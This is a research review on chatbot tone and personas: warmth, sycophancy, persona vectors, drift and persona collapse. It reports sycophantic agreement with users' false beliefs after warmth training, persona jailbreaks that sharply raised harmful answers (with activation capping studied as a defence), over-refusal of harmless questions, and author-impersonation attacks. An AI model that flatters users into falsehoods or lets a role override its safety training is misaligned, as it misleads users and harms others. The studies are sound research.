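On average, text by language models is usually more cheerful than text by people. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored sentences from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Text by people averaged 0.135, Google's Gemma 0.146, Llama 0.160 and GPT-4o 0.260. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), people's answers averaged 5.60 on a word-happiness scale from 1 to 9, and answers by models playing similar people averaged 5.99. The models used more positive words and avoided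 negative ones, even on topics that involved conflict.

Simulated conversations have the same bias. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found them significantly more positive than two collections of human chats, and warns that models talking to each other can reinforce one another's optimism. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, came closest to the human distribution.

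Some evidence also suggests that models express weaker emotion. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) compared human social media posts with models' replies and continuations, scoring each emotion from 0 to 1. Most of the models' text was less intense than the human posts, particularly in anger, fear, disgust and joy, and a bias towards cheerfulness would not explain the drop in joy.

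*DSIPA* (2026) measures flatness less directly, to detect model-written text. It rewrites a passage in a low-emotion style and records how much the sentiment changes. Human text generally changes more, especially when it is emotionally rich, which is consistent with model text having less emotion to remove. But if a language model does the rewriting, model-written passages may also change less because they already resemble its style.

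Other results conflict with the idea that model text is generally flat. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that studies consistently found model text more neutral than human text but disagreed about whether it was more positive or negative. In one study, news articles written by models contained less fear and anger than those written by people, while in another, hotel reviews written by models were more emotional than real ones. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they tested older models.

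Editing by a model can also add emotional language. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, positive language rose by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38% when models revised argumentative essays. People's own revisions typically changed any emotion category by less than 5%. The researchers counted words that a dictionary links to emotions, so an essay could score higher without sounding more heated.

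Genre and task appear to matter a good deal. None of these studies gave people and chat models the same range of situations, such as a bereavement and a broken printer, and compared how much their tone changed. There is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots have a mild positive bias than that they sound the same whatever they are told.

### OpenAI's written tone

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells them to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend (OpenAI, 2025). Their replies should be polite enough to show to a coworker, teacher or doctor, and warm without becoming "saccharine" or slipping into "therapy speak". The models should not increase emotional closeness on their own initiative.

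The document pairs good replies with bad ones, and several pairs reject a reply on each side of the preferred tone:

| What the user writes | Rejected as too cool | Rejected as too much |
|---|---|---|
| Feels a bit sad and asks how the model is | States that it is a language model without feelings | Claims to be down too, because cosmic rays keep flipping its bits |
| Asks how apps agree on encryption keys | Explains correctly but drily | Calls the method mind-boggling and an intricate dance |
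| Is grounded for coming home 15 minutes late | Lectures about responsibility | Suggests sneaking out of the window |
| Marvels at the orbits of the planets | Answers accurately but with detachment | Enthuses about a "finely balanced elliptical dance" |

A model that learned from examples like these would have a moderate tone by design. But OpenAI also wanted the tone to change with the situation. The approved reply to a user who has just got into law school begins "Yessss congrats!", and the rejected one asks whether the user feels ready for the work. A user whose father has died gets condolences and suggestions for support. In the variance formula, OpenAI wanted most of the variation to be between situations, with little within each one.

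Some parts of the tone were harder to change than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints in the conversation can override a "guideline", while a "user-level" default changes only when someone explicitly asks. Warmth and professionalism were guidelines, but being "rationally optimistic" was a user-level default, so a gloomy message alone was not supposed to change it. OpenAI added that optimism should not mean cheerful spin or sugar-coating.

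The same post shows that OpenAI considers some uniformity useful. A model rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions, and OpenAI argues that specific guidance makes behaviour more predictable because it "reduces variation across similar prompts". This argument covers the Spec's policies in general, and it applies to similar prompts, not to different situations.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change is meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions run out. The update removed most of the detailed style guidance, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*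 (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should still not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed more than style. The deletions included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz considers matters of character and wanted promoted instead. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, so a current model's tone is weak evidence about the rewrite's effect.

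### Claude's constitution and character training

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends, and states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. Anthropic cautioned in its announcement that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

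Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation than on fixed rules. The Decoder reports one of the company's examples of a rule that can backfire: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." Such a rule would make replies to very different problems end in much the same way.

Honesty rules can also affect tone. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude not to tell even the white lies that smooth social interactions, such as claiming to love a disliked gift. The writer Patrick McKenzie suspected that this rule explained why "See you later" drew the reply "I will be here when you return," which is strictly accurate but which few people would say. Many pleasantries are slightly untrue, so a model that avoids them has fewer ways to sound casual.

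Developers use the term "character training" for post-training that aims at a personality. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the aim as more than avoiding harm, and lists people who are curious, listen patiently and talk wittily among those it associates with good character. Companies publish little about the exact procedure, but *Open Character Training* (2025) sets out an open version with three stages:

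1. The researchers write a constitution by hand for each of 11 personas.
2. They generate pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and train the model on them with DPO.
3. They generate introspective text and use it for supervised fine-tuning.

The training started with small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that had already learned to act as assistants, so it adds the new character to the models' weights on top of an existing default persona.

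### Flattery, coldness and presets

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone several times in 2025, in opposite directions. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

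GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to flatter less, replaced GPT-4o on 7 August. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question", which it said were not flattery.

OpenAI also gave users more control. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a warmer default and added Professional, Candid and Quirky presets. In December it let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. The October 2026 Spec likewise includes an instruction to adapt style to people's preferences.

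These episodes show that a developer can shift a model's tone within days, so no particular level of warmth is built into language models. They also show why one default is hard to get right, since some users wanted back the warmth that others had found false. A preset doesn't necessarily make the tone less even, though, because someone who chooses a friendly one may get the same friendliness when asking about a bereavement as when asking about a printer.

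More praise does not reliably make a reply seem warmer. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. They rated critical replies the least warm, but in most conditions warmth ratings also fell once replies became openly flattering. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where ratings rose again for the most flattering replies. A moderate tone may therefore be what many people like best, as well as a compromise between two sets of complaints.

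### What happens when models are trained to be warm

Warmth can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) reports the main experiment on this. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives more detail on the training data. The researchers took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, containing 3,667 message pairs, and rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five chat models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

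To check that the models had become warmer, they used an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text was after two kinds of opening:

warmth = log P(text | "The friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

This is a simplified version, as the full measure covers close and distant relationships more generally. People also rated the new models' replies as warmer than the original models'.

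The researchers tested each model before and after the training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates rose on all four, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine. They also tried adding a mistaken belief or a sentence about the user's feelings to the questions.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
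|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the averages for the unmodified questions. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

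Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which scored 8.6 points lower on one of them. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

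For the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of conditions. If fine-tuning on those conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

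Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect, but it was smaller and less consistent. In the 2025 version, Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama when users stated mistaken beliefs.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how much of the damage comes from warmth. It compared warm rewriting with controls that used the same data. When models were fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, much of the decline came from the change in the kind of text they were trained on. The cold models' results in the earlier experiment don't rule this out, because training a model to be direct could have offset harm from training on the conversations.

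The criticism is only partial, because the same paper also found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy improved it but weakened factual recall and honesty about users' beliefs. The effects of warmth varied with the task, the model and the training method.

A reply can also be sympathetic without agreeing with the user. *FIGS* (2026) used 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one ended with the conclusion the facts supported and the other endorsed whatever the user thought. A model trained on warm text may still learn warmth and agreement together. The paper also found that an existing test labelled some replies as sycophantic when they were merely warm, so studies that use such tests could overstate how much a kind tone increases sycophancy.

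### A defect or a sensible default?

An even tone makes sense when a model knows nothing about the user. Suppose each user would like a certain level of warmth *w*, the model replies with level *t*, and the cost of a mismatch is (t − w)². The average cost is

E[(t − w)²] = Var(w) + (t − E[w])²

When a chatbot doesn't know which tone a user prefers, the expected squared difference between its tone and the user's preference is smallest if its tone matches the average preference. That tone may suit nobody exactly, but it avoids replies that are badly wrong for someone. A chatbot learns little about a person from a request for the capital of Australia, so a mild, polite answer is a reasonable choice.

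Many messages reveal something about the user's situation, *s*. The best tone is then E[w | s], the average preference among people in that situation. Adapting to it lowers the average loss by Var_s(E[w | s]), the first term of the earlier variance formula applied to what users want. An even tone is therefore a defect to the extent that people in different situations want different tones and their messages show which situation they are in. OpenAI's own examples reflect this view.

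The formula treats too much warmth and too little as equally bad, which may be wrong. The warm models in the *Nature* study lost the most accuracy when users sounded sad, which is when a warmer tone seems most appropriate. A developer worried about false reassurance has a reason to keep the default tone cooler than users would choose.

A restrained tone may also seem less cold than the complaints about GPT-5 suggest. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people rated a deliberately warm chatbot at 5.66 for warmth and a neutral one at 4.78. The difference was clear, but the paper describes even the neutral chatbot's score as above average. The participants were searching for information, but someone grieving might judge the same neutral tone differently.

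It is harder to establish how much of the evenness comes from training faults. Supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a narrow set of teacher models could reduce emotional range, just as it reduces other kinds of variety. Pooled ratings could also favour a tone that few raters dislike. None of the studies of emotion described here compared a base model with its chat version at each stage of training, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

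Some evidence suggests that a model can adapt its tone without becoming less honest. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, models trained to fit their tone to the task did better on honesty and sycophancy than models trained to be warm throughout. Training for consistent warmth increased empathy more reliably, and neither approach was best on every task.

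## How models follow a persona instruction, and where they fail

Someone who dislikes a chat model's default tone can request another with a persona instruction, usually placed in the system prompt. The instruction might name a film character, describe a patient tutor or specify short, dry replies. It makes some continuations more likely, but the default persona that post-training built into the model's weights still influences the output.

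Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, treat this competition as a product of two factors. For a possible action *a*, a persona *c* and the conversation so far *h*,

π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) · w(a | h)

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w is how readily the model produces it regardless of persona. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model would answer a question politely 80% of the time and sardonically 20%. An instruction that multiplies the odds of a sardonic answer by ten would raise the sardonic share to 71%. If post-training had already made the polite answer 99% likely, the same instruction would raise the sardonic share to only 9%.

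The formula is a way of organising measurements, but it doesn't describe how a network reaches its answer. To study that process, researchers look at the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token.

### Directions for traits

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes them as a tool for monitoring and controlling traits without retraining the model. The procedure in Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, has four steps:

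1. Write two contrasting instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it, such as "evil" and "harmless".
2. Have the model respond to the same questions under each instruction.
3. Have a judge model score every response from 0 to 100, both for coherence and for showing the intended behaviour, and discard those that score too low on either.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the remaining responses to each instruction, and subtract one average from the other.

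The result is the persona vector, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

The factor μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and *c* sets the strength. A positive *c* strengthens the trait and a negative *c* weakens it, without a persona instruction in the prompt.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the base training of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of base training. They could have formed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model writes coherent sentences. Steering towards evil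 reached full strength early in base training, while steering towards humour still barely worked at the end.

Vectors from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although their direction had changed considerably by the end of base training. Post-training had therefore kept existing directions, and it mostly weakened the traits. SFT reduced impoliteness, DPO reduced evil and sycophancy, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed little. Tests on Apertus, an open multilingual model, gave broadly similar results. These findings support the view that post-training selects a character the base model could already play. However, steering bypasses the prompt, so they don't show that an ordinary persona instruction works through the same directions.

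Post-training can also make a model respond more strongly to persona instructions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased the effect of a persona in Olmo 3 for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task. But the contrast between male and female personas shrank in all three tasks, so a model that responds more strongly to personas overall can still become harder to steer on one attribute.

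### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role, averaged the activations from the rest to get vectors for the roles, and looked for the main directions in which these vectors differed.

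The strongest direction was nearly the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The default persona lay almost at the edge of the consultants' end, but well away from the extremes on the other main directions. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of averages:

axis = (mean activation in the default persona) − (mean activation across fully played roles)

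A response's position along this axis indicates how far the model is from its default persona. For Llama, the traits furthest from the default were "edgy", "petty", "irreverent", "sarcastic" and "flippant". "Patient" and "diplomatic" were among the closest.

When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end of the axis by shifting their activations, the models took on assigned roles more fully. When they steered further, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. They also steered base models towards the assistant end of an axis taken from the matching chat models, and the base models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The default persona therefore seems to come largely from human characters in the base model's training text, with its identity as an AI added later.

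The main directions along which roles differ accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat, so they don't capture most of what changes from one answer to the next. All three models are also fairly small and old by late-2026 standards.

### Caricature

A model can adopt a persona and still produce a caricature. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed testing simulations of people for caricature by checking whether the answers differ from generic ones and whether they exaggerate the group's defining features. GPT-4's simulations were especially prone to caricature when they portrayed political or marginalised groups, or when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

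In a subtler kind of caricature, the model gets the character's voice and biography right but makes the choices it would have made anyway. To measure this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts into simulated worlds, choosing works whose plots no model could already know. They stopped each story a little past its midpoint and gave six models detailed descriptions of the characters. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then role-played the story from that point.

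At each important choice, the researchers ran the model again without the personality, keeping only the character's name, location and memories. A judge model rated both actions on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushed. It also decided which steps the persona supported, without seeing what the character did. The analysis covers 2,824 choices by characters whose personas had stayed recognisable in interviews.

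The characters' actions fitted their personas in 80% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. But for about three quarters of the choices, the action the model chose without a persona would have fitted too. The persona demonstrably produced a fitting action in only 7% (Gemini) to 18% (DeepSeek) of cases. The table combines the results for all six models.

| What the persona called for | Share of choices | Model did this with the persona | Model did this without it | Model did something weaker with the persona |
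|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 4.5% | 67% | 59% | 0% |
| Hold back | 6.8% | 69% | 66% | 3% |
| Press on | 52.9% | 86% | 80% | 3% |
| Openly oppose someone | 18.3% | 85% | 70% | 8% |
| Cross a line (by force, threat or deception, for example) | 17.5% | 80% | 66% | 20% |

The persona had the largest effect on the two most forceful kinds of action, but these were also where the models most often fell short of what it called for. One character was described as putting her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her confirmed this in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits, but it backed down at a point where the description called for force, as it also did without the persona. Across all the characters, interview scores hardly predicted how often a persona changed the model's choice.

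The low percentages overstate the failure in one way, because most people would make the same choice in many situations, so a faithful portrayal will often match the default. Two actions with the same label can also differ in ways that matter to the plot.

The failure is clearer in how the stories ended. In 39 of the 40 originals, the author resolved the central conflict, but only seven of the 240 simulated versions ended with a character achieving a goal. Most stalled, with every character holding on to their aims and waiting. The personas helped a little, since GPT's stories without them strayed even further from the originals in intensity and progress. GPT-5.6 Sol decided the consequences of actions in every simulation, so some of the shared caution may have come from it.

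### Drift over many turns

A persona that is convincing in the first reply may fade later in the conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers replaced the last message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instruction within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have inferred from the partner's messages.

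Li and colleagues suggested that fading attention was the cause. When a network produces a token, it assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers tracked the total weight on the system prompt:

attention to the system prompt = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the tokens *i* in the system prompt

In a smaller Llama 2 model, this total stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly over a growing text, the decline would have been smooth. The researchers presented the link between this decline and drift as a hypothesis, because they had seen only that the two occurred together. A method that boosted attention to the system prompt reduced drift with less loss of performance than two alternatives, which gives the hypothesis some support.

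Newer models still drift in longer tests. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues held conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models playing characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined, though less in larger models. The conversations fitted easily within the amount of text each model can handle, so the persona instruction was available throughout.

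*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 1,200 conversations in which one of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The researchers compared several kinds of reminder, given either on a fixed schedule or when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point.

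| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona repeated, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona repeated, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction naming the behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

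Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no consistent advantage. Telling the model which behaviours had faded helped far more than repeating the persona, although only these specific reminders were written by another model to fit each situation. The general reminders wore off quickly. On average, the rating changed by less than one point across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one.

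Some of the decline may be natural, since a real student who has already described being distracted in class might go on to talk about something else. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. Fine-tuning a model on a persona may keep it in character better than prompting does. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic meetings, fine-tuning reduced the average change in how recognisable the speakers were from 0.128 to 0.080.

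Researchers also use "persona drift" for a model's departure from its default persona when nobody has assigned another. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted unrelated questions into copies of long programming sessions. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite language. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like an assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after these sessions than after filler text of the same length. The change often appeared by the first measurement instead of building up.

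Lu and colleagues likewise found that models stayed near their default in conversations about coding but moved away from it in those about emotional problems or the nature of AI. This drift, and the drift from assigned personas back towards the default, could both happen if a model gives more weight to the recent conversation than to its starting character. That could also explain why Llama 2 adopted its partner's instruction.

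### Return to the default voice

When an assigned persona fades, the model usually returns to its default persona. In the test by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the characters' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from their intended values and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the last round, the researchers also found 41% fewer words and word combinations that distinguished the model with a persona from the model without one.

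Personas lasted longer in interviews about the character's life than in conversations about tasks such as recipes and travel plans. A recipe request resembles much of a model's post-training data, so it may trigger the assistant's usual answer and layout.

A single factual question may be enough to bring back a model's default voice immediately, even early in a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis. Practical and technical questions drew replies close to the default. The models in that test had no assigned persona, so the result suggests this effect on personas but doesn't show it directly.

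Questions about identity can have the same effect. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it in China. When they steered its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Unsteered models typically combined professional roles with their usual identity. In the role of a lawyer, for example, they offered legal advice but still described themselves as language models.

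Users benefit in some ways when a model drifts out of its persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona were generally worse at following other instructions than models without one, and that the gap narrowed as the persona faded. But a model told to act as a tutor who asks questions and doesn't give away answers fails at that role when it explains the answer directly, even if the explanation is correct.

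### Conflicts with honesty and safety rules

The economist's answer breaks the persona but is honest. Many scoring schemes, including the one in *Persistent Personas?*, count any mention of being a language model as a lapse. That is reasonable if the user has asked for a story, but it penalises the truthful answer when a user sincerely wants to know whether a person is replying.

A persona instruction can override much of a model's safety training, at least in the three open models that Lu and colleagues tested. They used "jailbreaks" that assign a character likely to help with something harmful. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone.

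The researchers then tried a fix called activation capping. Whenever activations moved too far from the assistant end of the axis, the software moved them back to a set minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the minimum. In Qwen and Llama, enforcing this minimum cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. It would probably also make harmless but unusual characters harder to play, because it limits how far the model can move from its default, whatever the reason.

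In the long conversations run by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models with a persona were at first more likely than models without one to answer harmful questions, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the personas faded, the models refused harmful questions more often. In conversations about the character's life, they also refused harmless questions more often. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first stayed in character and answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds, it refused to answer, "even for a fictional TV show".

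Commercial models may stop following a persona at a different point. In the story simulations, GPT-5.5 carried out 64% of the line-crossing actions its characters called for, while the other five models carried out 79% to 87%. The lower figure is not clearly better or worse, because the actions were fictional and a novelist would want a villain to carry out a threat.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

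In all these cases, the model could at least start to play the persona, but training can also weaken that ability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model favours one perspective when nobody specifies any, from steerability loss, where it can't adopt another perspective even when told to. A model with default collapse could still adopt other perspectives on request.

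To separate them, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values. For example, one copy might learn to always choose individual freedom, and another to always choose the needs of the group. Throughout training, the researchers tested each copy on new questions, with and without an instruction to follow a particular value.

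With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question when they had no instruction. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side, which they had followed easily at the start. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects in the models tested, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. The loss extended to subjects absent from the training questions. It took longer to appear when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a position that they no longer picked from a list.

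The models might have been able to identify the answer the instruction called for but not given it, or they might have lost the ability to identify it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models which of two answers expressed a given value. The models' ability to recognise the right answer fell along with their steerability, and steering seldom worked on questions where they failed to recognise it. The researchers then trained the worst-affected Llama models only to match answers to values. Recognition and steerability both recovered from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preference. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may reflect practice on a closely related task.

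In the two-factor formula, one-sided training makes w lopsided, so an instruction has more to overcome. The recognition results suggest that it also weakens q, which depends on understanding the persona. These experiments were deliberately extreme, whereas developers normally train on many goals at once. The results therefore show what this kind of pressure can do, but not how far current chatbots have lost the ability.

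### Persona collapse in advice

Advice is one area where deployed models show a strong default. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" to mean the stance of a single reply. A "Healer" comforts and a "Stoic" challenges, and both help people think for themselves. An "Enabler" comforts people without helping them think for themselves, and a "Doomer" criticises and offers no way forward. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

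The researchers compared human replies to 1,280 situations on Reddit with replies by GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model classed 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, one of five stances, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies. The effective number of stances, which is 1 if every reply takes the same stance and 5 if all five are equally common, was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. With other judges, the gap differed in size but had the same direction.

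In Olmo 3 7B, the share of Healer replies was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final version. SFT accounted for most of the increase, as it did for the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 Think models.

Guiding the model towards a different stance helped only partly. Given six attempts at each situation, the final Olmo model produced at least one constructive challenge in only 7.9% of the situations that called for one. It produced support at least once in 97.2% of the situations that called for support. Guidance based on a human's reply roughly tripled the rate for challenges, to between 22% and 23% on a smaller set of situations.

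Kumar and colleagues found that the model's activations contained better information about which stance suited a situation than its replies expressed. In the one-sided training experiments, by contrast, models mostly stopped recognising the alternative. A model can evidently have a narrow default either because it lacks information about what another stance requires or because it has that information but doesn't use it.

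Training the model to imitate the human replies made its replies as varied as people's, but the advice got worse. The replies contained more disagreement, but it was often poorly judged. Where people had challenged constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitation models' replies were cynical "Doomer" replies. Raters with experience of giving advice ranked these models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

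### Imitating one person's writing

A persona instruction can also ask for the style of a particular writer, usually with a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this with more than 400 ordinary authors. Models received some of an author's texts and a summary of what to write, but no description of the style. They partly succeeded with news and email, where convention determines much of the style, and did worse with blogs and forums, where people write more informally.

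Software can often distinguish a model's imitation of an author from the author's own writing, even when human readers may not. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text in the style of different authors, so any change in the software's score had to come from the style. The software did not accept the imitations as the real authors' work. Reinhart and colleagues similarly found that chat models kept a recognisable grammar even when continuing someone else's text.

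Deliberate attacks on verification software do better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes the evidence as contested and cites earlier work in which open models reached success rates of up to 78% at impersonating an author and 92% at hiding who had written a text. Impersonation is harder because the text has to match another person's habits rather than just depart from the writer's own. Both figures are the best results of methods designed to defeat the software, so they are a poor guide to what a user gets by pasting in three old emails. A model fine-tuned on an author's works can imitate that author more closely than one that is only prompted.

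### How researchers score adherence

The simplest scoring methods test things a program can check, such as whether a reply is in French or has fewer than 30 words. To score how well a model keeps to a character, researchers often ask it fixed questions during a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) asks a copy of the model the same questions about the persona before every turn and measures how far the answers have moved from the first ones. Using a copy keeps the test from influencing the conversation. But this only measures how the model describes its character, and the interviews in *ANIMASK* show that a model can describe its character perfectly and still make the choices it would have made without the persona.

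Other tests use a judge model to rate ordinary replies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used separate five-point scales for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. One of the researchers also rated 250 responses and agreed substantially with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.65). *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) uses 12 scales, which separate the character's voice from its behaviour and include one for repetitive, templated wording.

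A judge that sees one reply at a time can easily reward caricature, because catchphrases and exaggerated manners are visible in a single reply. To detect a change in the model's judgement, it would have to compare the reply with what the model would have done without the persona. It would also miss repetition across replies. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) reports that models trained without long conversations copied template-like replies from their examples. Those replies could still suit the character's personality, so the researchers added a separate score for variety across 20 exchanges.

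Several findings suggest that judges do rely on surface features, although they don't directly compare an exaggerated portrayal with a subtle one:

- In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), models with assigned beliefs played a game about splitting money. The judge often called a player consistent because its final move was valid, even when human annotators saw that its reasoning contradicted its persona.
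- *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether judges could tell from a dialogue which character was speaking, and concluded that they were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play.
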